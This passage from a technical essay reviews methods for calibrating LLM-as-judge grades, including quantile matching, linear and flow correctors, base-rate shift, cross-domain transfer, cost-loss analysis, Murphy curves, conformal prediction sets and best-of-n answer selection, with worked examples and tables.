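Streaming quantile matching, by Subasic and colleagues, corrects a judge's grades using only the overall distributions of judge and human grades. If F_J(j) is the share of the judge's grades at or below j, and F_H is the same for the human grades, the map is

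corrected grade = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j))

We find the percentile of the judge's grade in the distribution of the judge's grades, then take the grade at the same percentile in the distribution of human grades. The method is called streaming because it updates both distributions after each labelled item.

This formula can make a coarse grader less accurate. A, B and C each grade 60 percent of the 100 incidents "none". The panel's cumulative shares are 40 percent for "none" and 70 percent for "minor", so the formula turns "none" into "minor". It also turns "serious", the highest grade these graders give, into "critical". Their accuracy falls from 0.50 to 0.28. Using the middle of each grade's range instead of its upper end would leave both grades unchanged.

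The method did much better on real judges, which use more of the scale. Subasic and colleagues tested it with GPT-5, Kimi K3 and two smaller models on five datasets. The median mean absolute error (MAE) fell from about 0.77 to 0.53, and the share of exact matches rose from about 42 to 55 percent. None of the methods they compared worked on one dataset, BiGGen Bench, because each of its items has its own rubric and a single map has to correct many different kinds of error.

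The median Spearman correlation with the human grades, pooled over all methods and datasets, was 0.494 both before and after correction. The corrections changed how the judges used the scale but not how they ranked the answers. Subasic and colleagues also tried a version that keeps a predictive distribution for each item, but they report only errors in single grades and the match between overall distributions, so we don't know whether the predicted probabilities were reliable.

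A match between the overall distributions does not show how accurately a grader grades individual items. Grader E assigns grades at random in the right proportions and has no resolution, yet its overall distribution already matches the panel's exactly, so quantile matching changes nothing.

Matching the mean and variance of a judge's scores to those of the human scores can make a weak judge worse than giving every answer the average human score. If the judge's scores have a correlation below 0.5 with the human scores, the matched scores have a larger mean squared error than that constant score. To minimize this error, scores that correlate imperfectly with the human scores should vary less than the human scores do, but matching makes the variances equal.

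Climate researchers have met the same problem. *How suitable is quantile mapping for postprocessing GCM precipitation forecasts?* (2017) found that quantile mapping corrects bias in rainfall forecasts well, but can't ensure that their spread is reliable or that they are at least as skilful as climatology.

*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) proposes matching each judge's mean and standard deviation to human scores on 32 conversations between strangers. On 200 conversations in which people booked or changed flights with a voice agent or a human agent, the correction reduced the average distance between the judges' score distributions for overall success from 1.44 to 0.29 on a scale of 0 to 10. But when the judges had to pick which of two agents had handled the task better, none did better than always picking the agent with the shorter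 conversation, which was right 65 percent of the time. Human raters agreed with the majority of other raters 84 percent of the time. The correction couldn't have helped the judges choose, because it never changes which conversation a judge scores higher.

### Straight lines and curves

*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) compares two ways to correct a judge's scores using pairs of judge and reference scores. A Bayesian linear corrector fits a straight line and estimates the remaining scatter. A flow, which is a small neural network, moves each score continuously to its corrected value and can follow a curve. The references were GPT-4's scores for 1,700 answers on a scale of 1 to 5. Morandi simulated the judge's scores by adding a downward shift, a curve that no straight line can undo, and noise to the references.

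The table shows the results on 200 test items. The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the overall distributions of corrected and reference scores, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Corrector | Labels | MAE | Pearson correlation | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.738 | 0.896 | 0.156 |
| Linear | 100 | 0.356 | 0.896 | 0.031 |
| Linear | 1,500 | 0.359 | 0.896 | 0.037 |
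| Flow | 100 | 0.340 | 0.917 | 0.058 |
| Flow | 1,500 | 0.320 | 0.922 | 0.026 |

Morandi recommends the linear corrector for about 100 labels and the flow for 1,000 or more, but the evidence for switching is weak. The flow already had the lower MAE with 100 labels, so the linear corrector's only advantage was in the shape of the distribution, and that came from a single run. When Morandi repeated the linear fit with 50 random splits, its divergence with 100 labels averaged 0.060, about the same as the 0.058 from the flow's single run.

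The repeats do support the claim that a straight-line correction soon stops improving as labels are added. Its MAE averaged 0.387 with 100 labels and 0.384 with 1,500. The flow has a higher Pearson correlation because it makes the scores' relationship with the reference straighter, not because it adds information. A flow is one-to-one by design, so it can't reorder the scores.

The fitted slope is also a useful warning sign. Morandi suggests that if it is probably below 0.3, the judge hardly follows the reference and no correction will rescue it. (The paper also links a low slope to a judge that compresses the scale. This is backwards, since stretching compressed scores takes a slope above 1.)

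With very few labels, even a linear correction is risky. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) fitted linear corrections to different numbers of human-rated items and found that, with fewer than about 40, the 95 percent interval for the effect included zero. CORDIAL did better with 20 labels, probably partly because its starting assumptions favour parameter values close to no correction unless the labels support different ones.

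### When the base rates change

A correction that is perfect when we fit it can fail later, even if the model and the rubric stay the same. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, give the example of a bank that sends a customer's message to a human whenever its model is less than 90 percent confident. The bank chose this threshold when one message in ten was a complaint. After a service outage, four in ten are complaints, and the model may no longer be right 90 percent of the time when it is 90 percent confident.

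Suppose the shares of our incidents in the four grades change from 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent to 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, but incidents within each grade look the same as before. For example, 30 percent of the serious ones are still in the low group.

| Group | A's probabilities | Shares after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10, 0 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.30, 0 |
| High | 0.10, 0.30, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.01, 0.11, 0.30, 0.57 |

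Grader A was perfectly reliable before the change. Its reliability term is now 0.168, worse than overconfident B's was on the original incidents.

If we know the new base rates, we can correct this without new labels. The formula, which *MASH-Bench* (2026) applies to a classifier of mass-shooting risk, is

new probability of grade k ∝ old probability of k × new base rate of k / old base rate of k

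For grader A, it gives exactly the shares in the right-hand column. If we don't know the new base rates, we can estimate them from unlabelled items with the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm. We correct the forecasts using a first guess at the base rates, take the average of the corrected forecasts as the next guess, and repeat until the guess stops changing. This method works only if the forecasts vary enough. Grader A gives only two distributions, so all we can learn from unlabelled incidents is the share in the low group, and that one number can't determine the shares of four grades.

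The formula also assumes that incidents of each grade still get the same mix of forecasts, a condition called label shift. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) argues that this assumption makes no sense for weather, because today's atmosphere causes tomorrow's rain, not the reverse. For graders, whether it holds depends on why the base rates changed. In the collection from earlier sections where the low group makes up 90 percent of the incidents, each group has the same shares of grades as before. A's probabilities are therefore still correct, although the base rate of "critical" has fallen from 10 to 2.5 percent. Applying the formula would cut A's probability of "critical" in the high group from a correct 0.25 to 0.09.

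A few labels can help tell the two situations apart. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) notes that label shift leaves the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) unchanged. If a grader's AUROC at some threshold clearly differs between the old and new items, the formula doesn't apply.

Iqbal and colleagues tested Jev, the commercial decision model, on five text classification datasets. They changed the base rates by resampling the items, so label shift held by construction. They had no training data for Jev, so they estimated the old base rates from its average forecast on other items from the same source. EM lowered Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) after the shift by 0.027 on financial news and 0.018 on hate speech, but had no statistically significant effect on the other three datasets. Before any shift, Jev's ECE was already 0.095 on financial news and 0.279 on hate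 speech. Recalibrating on labelled items lowered the error much further, and Jev's initial miscalibration mattered more than the change in base rates.

*MASH-Bench* gives an example of correction failing because the forecasts lacked the information needed to identify a level. Its classifier never correctly identified the highest risk level on a new data source, even after its probabilities were corrected with that source's true base rates. The test used only the most likely level, so the probabilities may still have contained some weaker information.

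### Moving a correction to another task

Labels are expensive, so fitting a correction on one task and reusing it on another could save money. Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested such reuse in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, with 13 judges in eight domains, including mathematics, code, summaries and reading comprehension. Each judge stated the probability that an answer was correct. The study covers 1,176 transfers, each applying a correction fitted in one domain to the same judge's probabilities in another.

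The table shows the 448 main transfers, from eight small judges with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The harm rate is the share of transfers in which the correction made the Brier score worse. Temperature scaling fits only a slope, and Platt scaling also fits an offset.

| Correction | Fitted on | Average change in Brier score | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | Another domain | −0.052 | 0.34 |
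| Temperature scaling | Another domain | −0.147 | 0.13 |
| Base-rate correction (EM) | Another domain and unlabelled local items | +0.023 | 0.49 |
| Platt scaling | 16 local labels | −0.136 | 0.12 |
| Temperature scaling | 16 local labels | −0.171 | 0.09 |

In Afrin and Shihab's results, using local labels instead of labels from another domain lowered the harm rate from 0.34 to 0.12 for Platt scaling. For temperature scaling, it fell only from 0.13 to 0.09, a difference well within the margin of error. Afrin and Shihab emphasize the contrast between 0.34 for Platt scaling from another domain and 0.09 for temperature scaling on 16 local labels, but that comparison changes both the method and the source of the labels. Platt scaling's offset transfers poorly between domains because it depends on how often answers in the domain are correct. Correcting a judge that is consistently too generous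 requires an offset, so this kind of correction needs local labels most.

Temperature scaling left the judges only slightly better than always stating 50 percent, which would give a Brier score of 0.250. The best correction lowered their average score from 0.414 to about 0.243. It mostly removed overconfidence from judges that discriminated poorly, with an average AUROC of 0.61.

Platt scaling fitted on another domain was riskier for better judges. Four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters started with a score of 0.299, and the scaling made 55 percent of their transfers worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with a better score of 0.232, which the scaling worsened by 0.052 on average. Using 16 labels from the target domain instead improved its score by the same amount and never made it worse.

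In the 448 main transfers, the base-rate correction was the only method that made scores worse on average. It helped when Afrin and Shihab tested it on artificial data where only the base rates differed, but moving from mathematics to summaries changes much more than the share of correct answers.

No amount of unlabelled data can replace local labels entirely. Suppose a judge gives every answer in a new domain the same score. The true share of correct answers might be 25 or 75 percent, and the unlabelled answers would look the same either way. Whatever probability we assign, it will be off by at least 0.25 in one of the two cases. The difference in accuracy between two domains also poorly predicts how the Brier score changes under Platt scaling. The correlation was 0.25, with a 95 percent interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and only 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Measuring that difference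 also takes local labels, which would be more useful for fitting the correction.

The outcomes in this audit were binary, either right or wrong. On an ordinal scale, each threshold may need its own offset, and 16 labels contain little information about a rare grade. If 10 percent of incidents are critical, a random sample of 16 has a 19 percent chance of containing none.

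## When do the probabilities change a decision?

Correcting a grader's probabilities requires labelled items, so it is worthwhile only if it leads to better decisions. Suppose a team has to decide which of the 100 incidents a person should review. Whether grader A is more useful to the team than the overconfident grader B depends on how much a review costs.

### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists have studied this kind of choice since the early twentieth century. In the cost-loss model that Richardson describes in *Predictability and economic value*, a user can pay for protection or do nothing and risk a larger loss. If bad weather has probability p, doing nothing costs p times the loss on average. Protection is therefore cheaper when

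p > cost of protection / loss

For the incidents, protection is a review, and the loss comes from missing a serious or critical incident. If we set that loss to 1, the team should review every incident whose probability of being serious or worse is higher than the cost of a review. A gives a probability of 0.10 for the low group and 0.60 for the high group. B gives 0 and 0.90, C gives 0 and 1, and D gives 0.30 for both. In fact, 6 incidents in the low group and 24 in the high group are serious or worse.

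| Cost of a review | A | B and C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 (review all) | 8 (review high group) | 5 (review all) |
| 0.20 | 14 (review high group) | 14 (review high group) | 20 (review all) |
| 0.70 | 30 (review none) | 34 (review high group) | 30 (review none) |

If each review counts as a loss of 0.05, a team that uses A reviews all 100 cases and loses 5. With B, it reviews only the 40 cases in the high group, which loses 2, and loses another 6 on the serious incidents it misses in the low group, for a total of 8. If each review counts as a loss of 0.70, A's probabilities are too low to justify any review, so the team loses 30 on missed incidents. With B, it loses 28 on reviews of the high group and 6 on missed incidents, for a total of 34.

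Between 0.10 and 0.60, A, B and C all lead to the same actions, so calibration makes no difference. Outside that range, the best policy is to treat all incidents alike, and D's base rates alone lead to that policy. A's calibration helps there by showing that the sorting isn't good enough to act on.

A team with one fixed review cost could correct B's mistake by checking how often incidents in the low group turn out to be serious. Calibrated probabilities are more useful when several teams with different review costs use the same grader, because each can apply its own cut-off.

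The model assumes that reviewers catch every serious incident they see and have unlimited time. If they catch only 80 percent, the cut-off has to be divided by 0.8, so 0.20 becomes 0.25. If the team has time for exactly 40 reviews, it only needs to know which 40 incidents rank highest. Richardson adds that the model also assumes users can put a number on their losses and care only about average cost.

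### RPS as an average cost

A team that knew every reference grade would still pay to review the 30 serious or critical incidents. Any other team's excess cost is its total cost, including losses from missed cases, minus the cost of those 30 reviews. Let r be the cost of a review divided by the loss from a missed case. In units of that loss, an unnecessary review adds r to the excess cost, and a missed case adds 1 − r because the team loses 1 but saves the cost of the review.

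If the grader gives a probability of p, the team reviews the incident when r is below p. Averaging the excess cost evenly over all values of r from 0 to 1 gives

- ∫₀ᵖ r dr = p²/2 if the incident is not serious
- ∫ₚ¹ (1 − r) dr = (1 − p)²/2 if it is serious or worse

These excess costs are half the squared gaps that make up the Brier score at this threshold, so the Brier score is twice the average excess cost. For A, the excess cost averages 0.075 per incident (7.5 per 100), and the Brier score between "minor" and "serious" is 0.150.

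The ranked probability score (RPS) adds up the Brier scores of all thresholds. Choosing a grader by RPS therefore assumes that every threshold matters equally and that every cost ratio is equally likely.

Most real cost ratios seem to be low. Richardson lists estimates of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra aircraft fuel and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, focuses on ratios of about 0.01 to 0.2 for severe weather. If the ratios for our incidents were spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, A's average excess cost would be 5.5 per 100 incidents, and B, C and D would tie at 7.0. B would lose the small advantage it has over the base rates on RPS.

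The benefit also depends on using the right cut-off. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) compares cut-offs that match the cost ratio with cut-offs drawn at random. With random cut-offs, the average excess cost is half the mean absolute gap between probability and outcome. For a calibrated grader, this is exactly twice the cost with matching cut-offs, so A's average would rise from 7.5 to 15.

### Murphy curves

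A Murphy curve shows the excess cost at each cost ratio instead of averaging over them. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) scales the curve so that the area under it is half the Brier score. Dimitriadis and colleagues double the height so that the area equals the full score. The table uses the 2015 scaling and gives points on the curves for "serious or worse", per 100 incidents.

| Cost ratio | A | B | C | D |
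|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.20 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 0.50 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 15.0 |
| 0.70 | 9.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 15.5 | 1.5 |

A's curve is never above the others, so at this threshold no proper score can rank A behind any of them. The curves of B and D cross at 0.10 and 0.60, so the better choice between them depends on the user's cost ratio. C also beats D between those ratios, so a team with a cost ratio of 0.20 would do well to use C's grades despite C's negative overall skill score.

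At a cost ratio of 0.50, the excess cost is half the number of wrong decisions. A, B and C each get 22 of the 100 incidents wrong at this threshold, so each has an excess cost of 11. Accuracy at a threshold therefore measures a grader's performance only for users with that cost ratio. The log score averages over all ratios but gives very large weights to those near 0 and 1, which is why it penalizes B's zeros so heavily.

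Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2023) give a real example of curves that cross in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*. They compared automated thunderstorm probabilities for the seas north of Australia with an official version that meteorologists had edited. The official forecasts had the better Brier score, but they were worse for users who act at thresholds between 22 and 29 percent, because the meteorologists often capped probabilities just below 30 percent to match a separate forecast category, "thunderstorms possible". On a score that counted only the two category boundaries, 9.5 and 29.5 percent, the automated forecasts did slightly better.

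### When the top grade matters most

A team that worries mainly about critical incidents can give more weight to the highest threshold and to the cost ratios it expects to face. The score stays proper if these weights, like the threshold weights, don't depend on the outcomes. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) similarly uses a score that emphasizes small values of the decision threshold, on the grounds that they are the most relevant to society.

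The next table shows skill relative to the base rates at the cut between "serious" and "critical".

| Cost ratios included | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.17 | 0.07 | −0.11 |
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.23 | −0.38 |

The differences are much larger when only low cost ratios are considered. C always gives "critical" zero probability, so a team using it would miss all ten critical incidents however little reviews cost. Richardson describes a similar effect in forecasts of more than 20 mm of rain in a day, an event that occurred in about 2 percent of cases. The forecasts had a Brier skill score of only 0.06, but users with low cost ratios could get up to about 60 percent of the value of perfect forecasts.

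However, a score that emphasizes rare grades depends on very few incidents. At a cost ratio of 0.02, one missed critical incident has the same excess cost as 49 unnecessary reviews. None of the 60 incidents in the low group is critical, but if this were a real sample, the true rate could be almost 5 percent (the upper 95 percent limit), so a team with a ratio of 0.02 couldn't tell whether it was right to skip the group. Labelling more of the mild-looking incidents would help, as long as the evaluator weights them to match their true proportion.

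Repeated runs cause a further problem at low cost ratios because ten runs can't produce a probability between 0 and 0.10. If the grader's actual probability of "critical" is 0.05, there is about a 60 percent chance that none of the ten runs will give that grade. In Richardson's simulations, the ordinary Brier skill score improved little beyond 30 to 50 runs, but for an event that happens 1 percent of the time, users with low cost ratios could benefit from several hundred runs.

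### Sets of plausible grades

Conformal prediction replaces the probabilities with a set of grades that should contain the reference grade at a chosen rate, such as 90 percent.

1. Choose a measure of how badly a grade fits the grader's output, such as its distance from the grade the grader gave.
2. Calculate this misfit for the reference grades of n labelled items.
3. Sort the results and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off.
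4. For a new item, include every grade whose misfit is no larger than the cut-off.

If the new item comes from the same source as the labelled ones, its misfit is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 values. The set therefore contains the reference grade with at least 90 percent probability, however poor the grader's probabilities are.

*Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* measures how poorly each grade fits by the ranked probability score (RPS) the grader would get if that grade were correct. Moving from grade k to the next one changes the RPS by 2Fₖ − 1, where Fₖ is the total probability of grades up to and including k. This change is negative until Fₖ passes one half and positive afterwards, so the RPS is lowest at the median grade, and the resulting prediction sets have no gaps and always include the median. In tests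 on images and tabular data, when these sets missed the correct grade, they tended to miss it by fewer levels, although another method often gave smaller sets. The study did not test language model judges.

For grader A with a target of 75 percent, this method sets the cut-off at the 76th smallest RPS, 0.4325. Every low incident gets the set "none or minor", and every high incident gets "minor or serious". The sets contain 80 of the 100 reference grades, so they meet the target, but they contain only 26 of the 40 in the high group and none of the ten critical ones. With a target of 90 percent, every incident's set contains three of the four grades.

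The guarantee applies to the average over many items, not to a particular incident, group or grade. The same paper notes that conformal methods generally can't guarantee coverage for individual items without assumptions about the data. A set also doesn't give a team the probability it needs for the cost-loss rule. For example, "critical" may be missing from a 90 percent set and still have a probability above 0.05.

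*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine conformal methods with three judge models and a target of 90 percent coverage. On 1,600 news summaries, most methods came close to the target. On four reasoning datasets of about 200 items each, coverage was often between 70 and 88 percent. Widening the intervals to the nearest allowed grade raised it to about 90 percent in most cases.

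Sheng and colleagues suggest that the small samples caused the shortfall, but that may not be the reason, because the guarantee holds on average at any sample size and they averaged over 30 random splits. The shortfall may have arisen because some methods used the same items to learn the intervals and to set the cut-off. The worst result was 14 percent, from a method that adds neighbouring grades until the set holds enough of the judge's probability. If the judge puts nearly all its probability on wrong grades, this method can stop before it adds the right one.

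Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, built sets of possible grades for 240 summaries from the same collection by adding a fixed margin on each side of the judge's grade. For GPT-4o mini's fluency grades, the sets contained on average 4.99 of the five grades. For the same judge and criterion, one of Sheng and colleagues' methods gave intervals 0.92 levels wide with 89 percent coverage.

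GPT-4o mini's fluency grades were off by almost two levels on average, so a fixed margin has to extend that far in both directions. The other method learns from the labels where the human grades usually lie. Human fluency grades in this collection vary little, so that method's intervals can be narrow even if the judge hardly distinguishes the summaries.

Gupta and Kumar also report that judge and human grades differ more when the sets are wider, with a rank correlation of 0.58 across all judges and criteria. Within a single criterion, the correlation was only −0.01 to 0.34. They use the same margin for every summary a judge grades on a given criterion, so a set's width changes only when the end of the scale cuts it off. With a margin of one level, a grade of 3 gets a set of three grades and a grade of 5 gets a set of two. A reader who followed their advice to trust sets of one or two grades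 would then accept every 5 and question every 3, without any evidence about the individual summary.

### Choosing among answers to one prompt

Some systems generate several answers to a prompt and keep the one that a judge scores highest. Landesberg tested this by having GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47. But choosing the highest-scored answer achieved only 21 percent of the possible improvement over a random choice. The highest-scored answer was the best one 31.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance.

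Most of the agreement between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores came from differences between prompts. These differences accounted for 81 percent of the variance in the reference scores and 74 percent in GPT-5's. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.27.

Resolution can mislead in the same way. Suppose half of the prompts are easy and 80 percent of their answers are good, compared with 20 percent for the other prompts. A grader that gives every answer its prompt's average, 0.8 or 0.2, is perfectly reliable. Its Brier score is 0.16 and the base rates score 0.25, so its skill is 0.36. But it can't help choose between two answers to the same prompt.

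We can measure the resolution that matters for this choice by using each prompt's own base rates as the baseline. The grader in the example would then have a skill of 0. With only four answers per prompt, base rates computed from those same answers look too good, because their expected score is three quarters of what it should be. Multiplying the score by 4/3 corrects this.

Coarse scores made the choice harder. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 66.5 percent of the pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied. Landesberg simulated judges with the same amount of noise but different numbers of possible scores, to see what share of the possible improvement each would achieve.

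| Possible scores | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|
| Continuous | 57.6% |
| 20 | 54.9% |
| 10 | 51.1% |
| 5 | 40.8% |

A five-grade scale loses almost 30 percent of the benefit, but a 20-value scale loses little. The study's results suggest that weak discrimination between answers mattered more than the coarse scores, which Landesberg calls the main bottleneck. With continuous, normally distributed scores, the share of the improvement would equal the within-prompt correlation. That is 27 percent, not much more than the actual 21 percent.

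Breaking ties also helped only a little. In a sample of 500 prompts, averaging five scores per answer cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99 to 29 percent and raised the share of correct choices from 48.4 to 51.4 percent. The mean of a predictive distribution could also break ties, without repeated runs, but it would help only to the extent that the probabilities distinguish better answers from worse ones.

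GPT-5's direct comparisons captured some information that its scores left out. When two answers had the same GPT-5 score but different reference scores, GPT-5 was right about 78 percent of the time when it compared them directly. But direct comparison did worse than scoring when the task was to choose among four answers. In a pilot with 40 prompts, comparing all the pairs achieved 68.6 percent of the possible improvement, while scoring each answer separately achieved 79.8 percent.

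A stronger judge, GPT-5.2, made a larger difference. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, it had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and achieved 69 percent of the possible improvement. The result also depends on which answers are judged. Adding a deliberately bad answer to each prompt in the main test raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its share of the possible improvement from 21 to 67 percent, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the other answers apart.

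A team could also send some prompts to a better judge. The expected benefit of sending a prompt is the probability that the first judge chose wrongly, multiplied by how much worse its choice is when it is wrong. The cost-loss rule still applies, but the loss now varies from prompt to prompt.

Landesberg asked GPT-5 for a 95 percent interval around each score and selected the quarter of prompts with the widest intervals for checking. This method achieved 26 percent of the possible gain over random selection, compared with 5 percent for selection by the gap between the top two scores. The intervals were useful for choosing prompts even though they were too narrow, containing the reference score only 74 percent of the time.
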